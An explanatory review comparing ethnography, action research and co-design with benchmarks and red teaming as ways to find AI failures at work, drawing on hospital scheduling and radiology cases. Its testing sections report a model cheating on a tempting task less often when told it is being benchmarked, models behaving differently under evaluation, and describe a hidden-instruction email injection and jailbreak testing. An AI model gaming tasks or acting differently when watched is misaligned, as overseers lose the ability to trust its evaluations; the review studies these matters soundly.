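# Finding AI Failures with the People Who Do the Work: Ethnography, Action Research and Co-design Compared with Red Teaming and Benchmarks

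## What participatory research on AI failures is and where it comes from

Participatory research on AI failures studies how AI systems go wrong at work, with the nurses, clerks, teachers or journalists who do that work helping to set the questions, gather the evidence or judge the results. The case for it starts from the gap between how well a system does on tests and how useful it is at work. *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained* (Bhardwaj and Faraj, 2025) describes a Canadian hospital that was developing a model to predict the length of operations, where the recorded times in some specialties left out preparation. A model could score well against such records and still be of little use to the clerk who has to fill the operating rooms.

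Researchers work with the people concerned in three main ways. In ethnographic embedding, a researcher spends weeks or months inside a workplace or team, observing and recording what people do. In action research, researchers and staff change the work in planned cycles and learn from the effects. In a co-design workshop, professionals and researchers produce designs, criteria or tests together in a structured session.

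### Four levels of failure

A failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system, or the work people do with it, goes wrong. The definition includes the work because much can go wrong there even when the model's answers are right.

The simplest failures are errors in the model's output, such as predicting two and a half hours for an operation that takes four. Other failures arise in the interaction between user and tool, when a person misunderstands the system or it incorrectly registers what the person has done. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied an early example in a computerised help system for a large photocopier. The system could detect only menu selections and physical actions that changed the state of the machine, such as closing a cover, and had to infer from these alone which step of a procedure the user had reached.

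A workflow is the sequence of tasks, people, tools and handovers used to get a piece of work done. A workflow failure can occur even when the output is correct and the user understands it. For example, a surgery schedule that fits every operation's predicted duration still fails if clerks cannot rearrange it when an emergency case arrives or an anaesthetist is unavailable.

Designers most easily overlook the level of the organisation, with its rules, incentives and lines of responsibility. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) argue in *Holding AI to Account* that work on trustworthy AI typically considers one user facing one system. In their fieldwork in breast cancer screening and treatment-planning meetings, they found that clinicians constantly made their decisions defensible to colleagues and to the hospital. A clinician who acts on an AI system's suggestion has to account for it in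 the same way, so an explanation that satisfies one radiologist may still not help that radiologist justify the decision to the team.

A failure can appear at one level, such as a model's output, and have its cause at another, such as the organisation. At the Canadian hospital, surgeons sometimes entered a procedure code that got them the equipment they wanted but had a shorter average duration. "She always puts 2.5 hours," one clerk told Bhardwaj and Faraj, "but it's always at least 3.5 or 4." A model trained on those codes learns from mislabelled operations, and more data of the same kind would not remove the cause of its errors.

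### Work as imagined and work as practised

Many of these failures stem from a gap between what safety researchers call work as imagined and work as practised. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines work as imagined as the explicit or implicit assumptions people hold about how work should be done. Work as practised, which Hollnagel calls work-as-done, is what people actually do, on one occasion or routinely. The gap is usually small when people plan their own day, because they notice a mismatch at once and adjust. It widens when someone plans other people's work at a different time and in a different place, as software designers usually do.

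Hollnagel holds that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, though he allows that highly regular industries such as chip production come close at considerable cost. He advises treating the difference between what planners prescribe and what workers do as information about what shapes the work, not as proof that the workers are right and the planners wrong.

The scheduling project shows how a system can adopt one side's view of the work. Describing the clerks' job, a surgeon told Bhardwaj and Faraj, "They just fill the slots. We've already made the decisions." The developers built the system around surgeons' priorities and administrators' waiting lists, without involving clerks or nurses in the design. But during 82 hours of shadowing, the researchers watched clerks judge from informal cues whether a patient was really ready for surgery, and allow for surgeons who habitually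 overbooked or finished early.

Some of this is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people use but can't fully put into words or rules. Suchman's thesis opens with a comparison, borrowed from earlier anthropology, between a European navigator, who plots a course and keeps to it, and a navigator from Truk in the Pacific, who steers by wind, waves and current. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. Other knowledge missing from a specification is easy to put into words. A clerk can say which surgeon runs late, for example, but the developers didn't involve a clerk. An interview might recover this kind of knowledge, while learning tacit knowledge requires watching people work or working alongside them.

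### Where the three methods come from

The psychologist Kurt Lewin coined the term "action research" in a 1946 paper on minority problems. *Using an innovative assessment approach on a real-world group based software project* (2016) recounts that he meant research that compares the effects of different forms of social action and itself leads to action. He described it as a spiral of steps, each a circle of planning, acting and finding out the results. Between 1939 and 1946, some of his former doctoral students ran experiments along these lines at Harwood, a textile factory in Virginia, where workers took part in group decisions. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen reviewed those experiments in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (2017) and found participation only "to a certain degree".

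The approach then fell out of favour with social scientists who wanted detached measurement. Dos Santos and Travassos (2013), in *Action Research Can Swing the Balance in Experimental Software Engineering*, trace its revival to education in the early 1970s, when reformers wanted teachers to study their own classrooms. Professionals who had previously applied theories from social science now tested the theories implicit in their own practice.

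Most later versions of action research build on a cycle that Gerald Susman and Roger Evered published in 1978. Its five stages are diagnosing the problem, planning an action, taking it, evaluating the result and specifying what the participants have learned. In the scheduling case, a team might diagnose why clerks keep redoing the computed schedule, plan a trial in which clerks correct the predicted durations, run it for a month, compare overruns before and after, and write down which corrections helped and why. The next cycle would start from there. Cycles are slow. *Commitment Nets in Software Process Improvement* (2019) reports that a single cycle takes from months to a year, and only one of the four cases in that project reached a second. This is a serious limitation, because a second cycle lets the team test whether the lesson of the first holds. Dos Santos and Travassos, who favour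 the method, also found that action research studies in software engineering needed more rigour and control.

Ethnography owes much of its standing in system design to Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, whose 1985 thesis became a book in 1987. She studied a photocopier's help system. Users answered questions about their originals and the copies they wanted, and the system matched the answers to a job description and retrieved a plan for that job. It then displayed the plan one instruction at a time and inferred the user's progress from changes in the machine. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was following the plan, but users had never seen the plan and had to work out from each instruction what they were supposed to do.

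Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources for acting and for explaining their actions afterwards, but that a plan is always vaguer than the action and leaves out the improvisation that made the action succeed. A machine designed as if the plan were the action will therefore misidentify what its users are doing. Anderson, writing on ethnography in system design, says this study did more than any other to show what fieldwork could offer designers, because its evidence came from an interface whose makers had expected it to avoid the familiar problems. Suchman analysed people's first encounters with one machine, which is much narrower than ethnographic embedding as defined above.

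Co-design workshops come out of participatory design, which Kuhn and Winograd's *Participatory Design* (1996) traces to Norway in the early 1970s. There the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metal Workers' Union on how its members could influence the computer systems being introduced in their factories. According to Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, researchers were at first meant to carry out the investigations while local unions served as reference groups, but this plan failed because union members could not apply the findings to their daily work. Local unions then picked the problems, and groups of members met at least twice a week to investigate them with the researchers' help. The work led to a new post, the "data shop steward", and to a national agreement in 1975 that gave employees' representatives access to documentation on new systems.

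Later Scandinavian projects turned from influencing systems to designing them. In UTOPIA, which began in 1981, graphic workers and researchers developed tools for newspaper page make-up and image processing, each side learning enough of the other's trade to contribute. Bødker (1996), in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, counts the hands-on design methods as the project's main achievement, but sees a drawback in that it worked with printers and typographers when journalists and managers also had significant interests in the same newspapers. In a later project at the Aarhus branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, the researchers dealt with managers as well as staff. Ten people from the office and six researchers held a three-day seminar, effectively a co-design workshop, where they tried out mock-ups and prototypes and used a game to play through changes to the organisation.

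Researchers also combine these methods. In *Action Research with Industrial Software Engineering*, Dittrich, Bolmsten and Seidelin (2024) begin every cycle of action research with ethnographic fieldwork, both to have a baseline for later comparison and to learn the reasons behind practices that look odd from outside. They then use workshops to decide what to change.

### Degrees of participation

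Workers have very different amounts of power in research described as "participatory". Those with the least are informants, whom researchers observe or question, and annotators, who label data or grade outputs. Advisers comment on choices that others make. Co-investigators help decide what to study and what the evidence means, and workers with a veto can stop the system.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) presents a similar scale, which builds on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of civic participation. Its four modes are consulting people about their preferences, including them in deliberation, collaborating with them on candidate designs, and giving them authority over the outcome, which it calls "own". *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied these modes to 59 works that used scenarios to explore the future of computing, and found that consultation was the most common, with 21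 works, followed by collaboration with 17.

Workers at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, went through most of these degrees in the 1970s, when the State Railways wanted to introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management's project groups interviewed the workers about their jobs and divided the answers into timed steps, so that the computer could tell a worker when to crawl into position and which pin to remove. The workers were informants for a system that would take decisions away from them. Union representatives sat in the same groups as advisers, but Ehn, a researcher on the union's side, judges their chances of influence "more or less illusory", because how the shop would plan its work was never on the agenda.

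In 1976 the union set up its own investigation, with 14 members and help from researchers in a project named DEMOS. At first it wanted the researchers only to check the timings. In discussion, the union and the researchers agreed that the loss of skill was the larger danger. With greater power over the inquiry, the union widened it to production planning as a whole. The group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until there was an agreement on its design and use, and management officially accepted this. This fell short of a legal veto, because the Swedish codetermination act of 1977 required employers to negotiate before major changes but left the decision to them if talks failed. Ehn describes his own account as partisan, and the DEMOS researchers did not evaluate the long-term effects themselves.

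Participation without resources can leave workers worse off. Bødker describes users who join a design project while keeping their normal workload and who cannot meet fellow workers during working hours. Management still makes the decisions, and it can later claim that "the users" consented because they were present.

### The vocabulary of testing

Developers usually look for AI failures with benchmarks and red teaming rather than participatory research. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave badly to find its weaknesses.

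Scoring often depends on a ground truth, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. The recorded time is an obvious, though imperfect, measure that could serve as ground truth for the length of an operation. Bhardwaj and Faraj argue that no stable ground truth exists for the schedule as a whole. A nurse manager at the hospital asked whether a patient who had waited almost a year or a patient with cancer should go first, and the staff had no single rule for deciding.

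Two kinds of validity affect how far a score can be trusted. Ecological validity is how closely a test's conditions match those in which people use the system. This concern is older than AI. According to the website For Work / Against Work, the neuropsychologist André Ombredane and the statistician Jean-Marie Faverge found that the aptitude tests of their day did not correspond to real work tasks, and in 1955 they published a founding text of French-language ergonomics. Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A trial with clerks in a real scheduling office would have high ecological validity, but it would have low construct validity if it measured the quality of their scheduling only by how fast they filled the rooms.

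A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for someone to check. "The system should respect workers' skill" is too vague to qualify. The Örebro union came much closer when it demanded that rationalisation not lead to work measurement of individuals or groups, since anyone can find out whether a system is timing people.

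## What benchmarks and red teaming find, and what limits them

The main attraction of benchmarks is that a developer can quickly run a new version of a model on thousands of test cases, repeat the run after every change and put a rival model through the same cases. This takes far less time than the many hours Bhardwaj and Faraj spent shadowing staff to learn how one hospital schedules surgery. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies that criticise benchmarks, but still notes that AI providers find benchmarks comparatively cheap and quick, and can run them regularly while a model is in development.

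Red teaming reaches cases that fieldwork would rarely encounter. A researcher could sit in a scheduling office for years without seeing anyone attack the software, and nobody would want to learn how a hospital chatbot answers a suicidal patient by waiting for one to write to it. Testers can simulate both situations in an afternoon. They can also track whether defences improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has measured how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

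### From a task to a score

Suppose a developer wants a benchmark for models that predict how long operations will take. The developer first turns the job into a task with fixed inputs (the procedure code, the surgeon and the patient's age) and a fixed output (a number of minutes). The developer then assembles a test set of perhaps 5,000 past operations, each paired with the answer that will count as correct, called the ground truth. These cases are kept out of the training data, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen and still fail on new ones. The developer also chooses a metric, such as the average error in minutes. The model then answers every case, a program compares each answer with the ground truth, and the average goes on a leaderboard beside the scores of other models.

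A program can check an answer given in minutes more easily than it can check a discharge letter. For open-ended text, developers write a rubric with criteria such as "names the drug and the dose". People or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) then mark each answer against the rubric.

People make all the important decisions before a benchmark is run. A flaw in the recorded times, such as the missing preparation at the Canadian hospital, affects every model's score. It can also be hard to find out who made a test set and how. One study cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that more than 70 percent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. Running a benchmark can also be expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark.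 These weaknesses now have legal consequences because the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several places, including its rules on the accuracy of high-risk systems.

### How a red-team exercise runs

The name "red teaming" comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red for the enemy. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and October 2024.

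A red-teaming exercise begins with a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, through which system and with what result. Microsoft's team recommends starting from the possible harm and working backwards to its possible causes. For an assistant that summarises email, the harm might be that an employee clicks on a malicious link. A scammer could cause this by sending a message containing hidden instructions, because the model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text in somebody else's email.

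The organisers then choose testers, who may include security specialists and experts in the system's subject. The testers probe the system by hand and with automated tools that produce many variations of a request. For each failure, they record the weakness, its likely effect and the steps that led to it, so that others can reproduce it. In triage, the team ranks the failures by severity and likelihood and decides which ones need action. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes. Another round of testing can show whether a fix worked and whether it introduced a new weakness.

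Several of the paper's eight lessons concern where to look for failures. Simple methods often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and the most effective attacks targeted the whole application, including its databases and filters. In one video-processing product, the vulnerability was an outdated software component, a conventional security flaw that no benchmark of the model would have revealed. Automation let the team test more widely and estimate how often a failure occurs, which matters because a model may give different answers to the same request. But the team warns against removing people from the process. It found LLM judges adequate for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where it turned to specialists.

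The team also distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking, because benchmarks can measure only harms that somebody has already defined, while red teamers can find new kinds of harm and then help write benchmarks for them. They expect the work never to end, because defenders can make attacks harder but can't rule them out.

The most relevant lesson for workplaces is that users can trigger failures without being hostile. In one Microsoft operation, testers asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying anyone's gender, produced 50 images per request and labelled the people by hand. In another, they wrote to a chatbot as users in distress. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does, and they complain that most research assumes an attacker. But Microsoft's testers invented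 these innocent users. A tester can more easily imagine a bereaved person typing into a chatbot than a surgeon entering a misleading procedure code, because imagining the surgeon requires knowing the hospital.

### Who does the testing and who judges the results

Microsoft's team is large and well established. Two interview studies describe red teaming by people with fewer resources, and in both, the systems' eventual users are mostly absent.

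For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused datasets of prompts for red teaming language models. All had computer science backgrounds, and 15 were PhD students. None had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming, although one said that machines can't reliably judge some categories of harm and that professionals have to assess the accuracy of dangerous answers. Nineteen tested only single exchanges of one request and one reply, which would miss failures that build up over a long conversation.

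Most participants saw the job as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and valued coverage and a high success rate. Few asked who would be harmed. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm, though one removed 100 prompts about copyright from a standard collection because he disagreed with the labels.

Practitioners rely on LLM judges and other automatic classifiers, largely because there are too many outputs for people to read. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions. Another, who used several automatic judges, found that the same prompt could receive different scores on different occasions. Participants trusted human evaluators more, but only eight included any human evaluation. Most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators, who were often students, collaborators or anonymous online workers.

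The researchers found these participants through public datasets and papers, and only three worked in industry, so the study is better evidence about academic practice than about companies. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides more direct evidence about companies, based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it, including product managers and outsourced testers. The participants were 26 years old on average, and more than half had under a year's experience. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. In another project, six junior testers faced a defending "blue team" of 17 senior engineers.

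Red teaming tended to start late. Eleven participants said it began only after the software had been built, and four said it began just before release, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day the boss had hinted that the blue team should win. Some organisations looked only for failures that a regulator would punish. A participant who tested a government chatbot had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would target the least compliant.

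Few of the testers drew on research with users. When interviewers asked whom they were protecting, the testers gave vague and differing answers. Inviting professionals may not solve this. In one case from the interviews, a company asked psychologists to advise on an AI therapy product. They supplied sound questionnaires but did not know how people would react to getting them from an AI. Users were often confused or dissatisfied, and the company had to shorten the questionnaires.

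Both studies rely on interviews, and the second covers one country and a young, mostly male group, so neither can show how common these practices are. Their findings agree with the argument in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) that red teaming began as a way of questioning plans and has narrowed to looking for flaws in finished models. Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI and who might be worse off if it is used. A team that did this for the surgery schedule could have noticed that the project involved no clerks.

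### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teams increasingly report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system misbehave, according to a judge. Developers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support these claims, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly.

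They take one published comparison of two automated attack methods, in which the first had a success rate of 89 percent against a Llama 2 model and the second only 31 percent. The first method, however, sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and counted the request as a success if the response that scored highest passed the judge. The second got one response. If a single try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* tries works is

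1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1 percent and *K* at 392, the result is 98 percent, so an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 would appear to succeed almost every time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone could achieve. An earlier study had sent 160 undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model once each and reported a success rate of 31 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, on a setting that made the model's answers more random, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best special method in the earlier study had reached 88 percent. The two studies used different judges, so these last two figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the success that seemed to come from skill may have come from repeated attempts.

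Either way of counting can be right, depending on the purpose. The higher figure matters more when the concern is a determined attacker, who can try 392 times. Honest users also use a system many times. If staff on a ward use a tool 400 times a month and it makes a particular error once in a hundred uses, they will see that error about four times a month. A comparison should give both systems the same number of tries, and that number should suit the situation in question.

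Prompts can also be wrongly labelled as harmful. Of ten prompts in the earlier study that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Another prompt, labelled harmful under adult content, asked for tips on using dating apps. If a model answers that prompt, the attack success rate rises even though the model did nothing wrong.

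Even with good prompts and equal tries, an imperfect judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Let α be the true rate of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate it will report on average is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks really succeed half the time against both systems. On the first system's answers, the judge catches 76 percent of successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46 percent. On the second system's answers, it catches 90 percent of successes and miscounts 30 percent of failures, so it reports 60 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time in both cases, yet the second system looks much less safe. In a similar real case, one study found that its judges often mistook a distinctive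 safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that error with other models.

The same reasoning applies to any benchmark with an LLM judge, including one for discharge letters or news summaries. The critique does not apply to red teaming that aims only to show that a failure is possible. For example, one reproducible case of a scheduling assistant leaking a patient's name is worth fixing, whatever the failure rate.

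### Limits that a better test set would not remove

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI into three orders. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of using it, such as changes in how people behave, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. On their account, benchmarks measure only first-order effects, such as how often a model gives the most accurate answer. Other methods are needed to find out whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work.

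Some of the limits they list are specific to particular benchmarks, and a careful developer could reduce them. Test questions leak into training data and inflate scores. Many benchmarks are only in English, involve few of the people a system affects, and test a single request and reply. Others use exams designed for people, such as college admission tests, which may not measure the same thing in a machine. Developers also tune models to leaderboards until higher scores no longer reflect real improvements. Benchmarks inform minimum standards but rarely define adequate performance for a given purpose.

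A fixed set of questions also misses failures that emerge only in a particular setting or over a longer period. For example, it is hard to write a test item that naturally produces over-reliance, since nobody can rely too much on a system during a single question. Schwartz and colleagues consider the biggest weakness of benchmarks to be that they leave out how people interpret and act on outputs. In the surgery office, a benchmark would leave out the clerk who knows that one surgeon always runs late and quietly corrects the prediction, so it couldn't show whether the schedule works because of the model or the clerk.

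*Reality Check* proposes that stakeholders first specify the context and the problem. Red teams would then look for failures, and field tests would show how far those failures occur in regular use. The US standards agency NIST has tried combining red teaming and field tests in a three-level testing programme. As a position paper, *Reality Check* argues for this approach but does not show that it would catch more failures for the same money.

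### Benchmarks made from professional work

Benchmark developers have answered part of this criticism by building tests from real jobs. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write a separate rubric for each of 5,000 health conversations, listing what a good answer should and should not contain. An LLM judge then marks answers against the rubrics, so the physicians define good performance without doing the repetitive marking. In a workshop, journalists have also defined good performance for newsrooms.

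OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on whole pieces of work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including nurses, journalists and social workers, contributed tasks based on their own jobs. Other members of the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. With this method, tasks don't need a single correct answer, and graders can consider qualities that are hard to put in a rubric, such as whether a report looks fit to send to a client.

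The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, grades a change to a program by whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for the code, would merge it. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison.

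These are much better tests of working ability than a multiple-choice exam, and the rise in scores on the *Remote Labor Index* within about a year is real progress on actual projects. The maintainer's standard also covers a little of the organisational context, because a correct change can still break a project's conventions or be too hard to maintain.

But the tests favor work that someone has already specified. A freelance project is work that a client has been able to describe and hand to a stranger. Much of what clerks, nurses and social workers do never takes that form. Clerks keep revising a surgery schedule, for example, so it is never finished in the way a logo is. In a *GDPval* task, a professional has also written the instructions beforehand, so the task doesn't test whether the model can detect a mistaken request.

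Professional benchmarks also stop grading once the output is delivered. *HealthBench* scores the advice but can't show whether a frightened patient understood it. *FrontierCode 2.0* can show that a maintainer would accept one change, but not how review quality changes when forty such changes arrive in a morning. Of the four levels of failure, these benchmarks have made testing far more demanding for outputs, but they cover interaction only in part and reveal little about the workflow or the organisation.

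### Models that recognise a test

Every staged test, however realistic, assumes that the system behaves much as it would at work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens this assumption. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often remark that an interaction is an evaluation and speculate about its purpose.

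A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) looked for such a change using a task that offered the model a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when an added line told it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did exploit the flaws in an ordinary programming task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a clean record on recognisable honesty tests would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in routine work.

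Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was widest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

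The two results may conflict less than they appear to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a benchmark, but it also showed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's purpose. Models may also differ in how they react. Either way, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score, because a test may make a model look better or worse than it is.

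One response is to rely less on staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring of models during training and after deployment. Monitoring covers real tasks, but it often depends on one model reading another's actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Such a monitor also has access only to what passes through the system. If a nurse reads the AI's summary, distrusts it and goes back to the original notes, the log will show that the summary was delivered without error.

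## Ethnography: watching the work that AI enters

An ethnographer can notice what a system's log misses, such as a nurse's distrust of a summary, by being there when it happens.

Three health care studies each examined AI at a different stage. Bhardwaj and Faraj watched developers design the Canadian hospital's scheduling tool. Researchers at a US hospital followed managers who were deciding which tools to adopt, and a team from Google observed nurses in Thailand whose clinics already had a finished tool.

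### How an embedded study proceeds

To begin an embedded study, a researcher needs the organisation's permission and some trust from the people at work, and the terms of access largely determine what the study can find. Bhardwaj and Faraj had access to both the design meetings and the office where clerks build the surgery schedule. With access to the meetings alone, they would have heard surgeons describe the clerks' job without being able to check the description. They attended 23 meetings, totalling 27.5 hours, and shadowed the clerks in 22 sessions that averaged just under four hours each.

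Shadowing means staying beside someone through ordinary work and asking short questions when something is unclear. The researcher writes field notes at the time or soon afterwards, and tries to keep observations separate from interpretations. For example, if a clerk leaves a gap after the second operation, the researcher records the gap as an observation. The idea that the clerk expects this surgeon to overrun is an interpretation, which the researcher can check by asking.

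Researchers can't write everything down, so they follow up moments of trouble. Bhardwaj and Faraj often started from an episode that a participant had flagged as a breakdown, a mismatch or a source of discomfort. They traced it through their field notes, the meetings and 20 internal design documents to find out how people had interpreted it and whether anyone had resolved it. They also held 36 formal and 20 informal interviews, which let them compare what people said about scheduling with what the clerks did. Researchers can also use this comparison to correct their own misreadings, since a skipped step may look careless until the clerk explains that the form is always wrong for that kind of operation.

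The last stage is coding, in which researchers label passages in their notes and transcripts, group similar ones and revise the labels as new material comes in. At the US hospital, the researchers first wrote a chronological account of how managers had evaluated each tool. When they compared the accounts, they noticed that for all five tools the managers began with published accuracy scores and ended up questioning how good their own experts were. The researchers would have missed this on a single visit, because the managers' opinions changed over months. Coding depends on judgement, so another team might group the same notes differently.

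People may also behave differently when somebody is watching. A clerk might follow the official procedure more closely, or invent a reason for something done out of habit. Longer observation helps with the change in behavior, since the schedule still has to go out and few people can keep acting differently for 82 hours. It helps less with invented reasons, though researchers can compare an explanation with what the same person does on other days. Being watched will still have some influence.

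### High scores and disappointing pilots

In late 2018, radiology departments faced a rush of new AI products. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how managers at a large US hospital, called Urbanside in the paper, decided which products to trust. The researchers observed the radiology department from January to November 2019, sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews, interviewing some people more than once. The 23 managers were radiologists, and most still diagnosed patients every day or week.

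The managers looked first at a measure called AUC, for "area under the curve", which radiologists had used for decades to judge imaging equipment. A diagnostic model typically gives each scan a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area beneath it. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one:

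AUC = P(score of diseased case > score of healthy case),

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.93 therefore doesn't mean that 93 percent of diagnoses are right, and it leaves open which threshold a hospital should use.

The AUC also depends entirely on the labels. For example, four scans labelled as cancer and five labelled as healthy make 20 pairs. If one of the "healthy" scans contains a cancer that the labeller missed, and the model gives that scan the highest score and ranks the others perfectly, 16 of the 20 pairs count as right. The model's AUC is 0.80, even though it made no mistake. A model that repeated the labeller's error and ranked the other scans perfectly would score 1.

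The managers knew that labels mattered and at first checked who had made them. One said she would trust the bone-age tool more if experienced paediatric radiologists had labelled its data than if college students had. The managers then ran pilots on the hospital's own cases and scored the results mostly against the opinions of their own experts.

| Tool and task | Score reported by developers | Answers used in the hospital's pilot | Result |
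|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outline three regions on an MRI scan | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 (a measure of overlap) | One senior neuroradiologist's outlines | Taken further |
| Bone age: estimate skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of two radiologists' estimates | Taken further |
| Chest triage: sort X-rays by disease and urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Consensus of two chest radiologists | Taken further |
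| Mammogram: mark lesions as malignant or benign | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Undecided |
| Breast ultrasound: classify a lesion that a doctor has marked | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist's judgement | Undecided |

None of the five met expectations. When the brain tumour results appeared on screen, one manager said, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it." That was plainly the tool's error, but the other disappointments were harder to interpret, and the managers spent much of the following months working out what had gone wrong.

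For bone age, doctors compare a child's hand X-ray with an atlas of reference images, but they use different atlases and methods, even within one hospital, so the tool might simply have learned another standard. One manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we are." For the brain tumours, the managers looked at their own neuroradiologist's outline on the screen and found patches they didn't like in it either. They then described quite different ways of drawing the same tumour.

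In the chest section, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal" because of how they planned to use the tool. This changed how many patients would move to the front of the queue, although the model stayed the same.

### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is the part of expertise that people can write down as an answer, such as "malignant" or "eleven years and two months", and it is the only part that a label records. Know-how is the practised skill that experts use to reach an answer they can rely on, especially when they are unsure. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram looks at the patient's earlier images, orders an ultrasound or a biopsy, asks a colleague, or sees the patient again in a few months.

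In the developers' study of the mammogram tool, radiologists read each mammogram without the patient's earlier images, so that they and the software would have the same information. The managers understood the reason, but radiologists regard ignoring earlier images as malpractice. "But it's not even close to real practice," one of them said. The tool's reported advantage was therefore over radiologists who couldn't use images they would normally consult.

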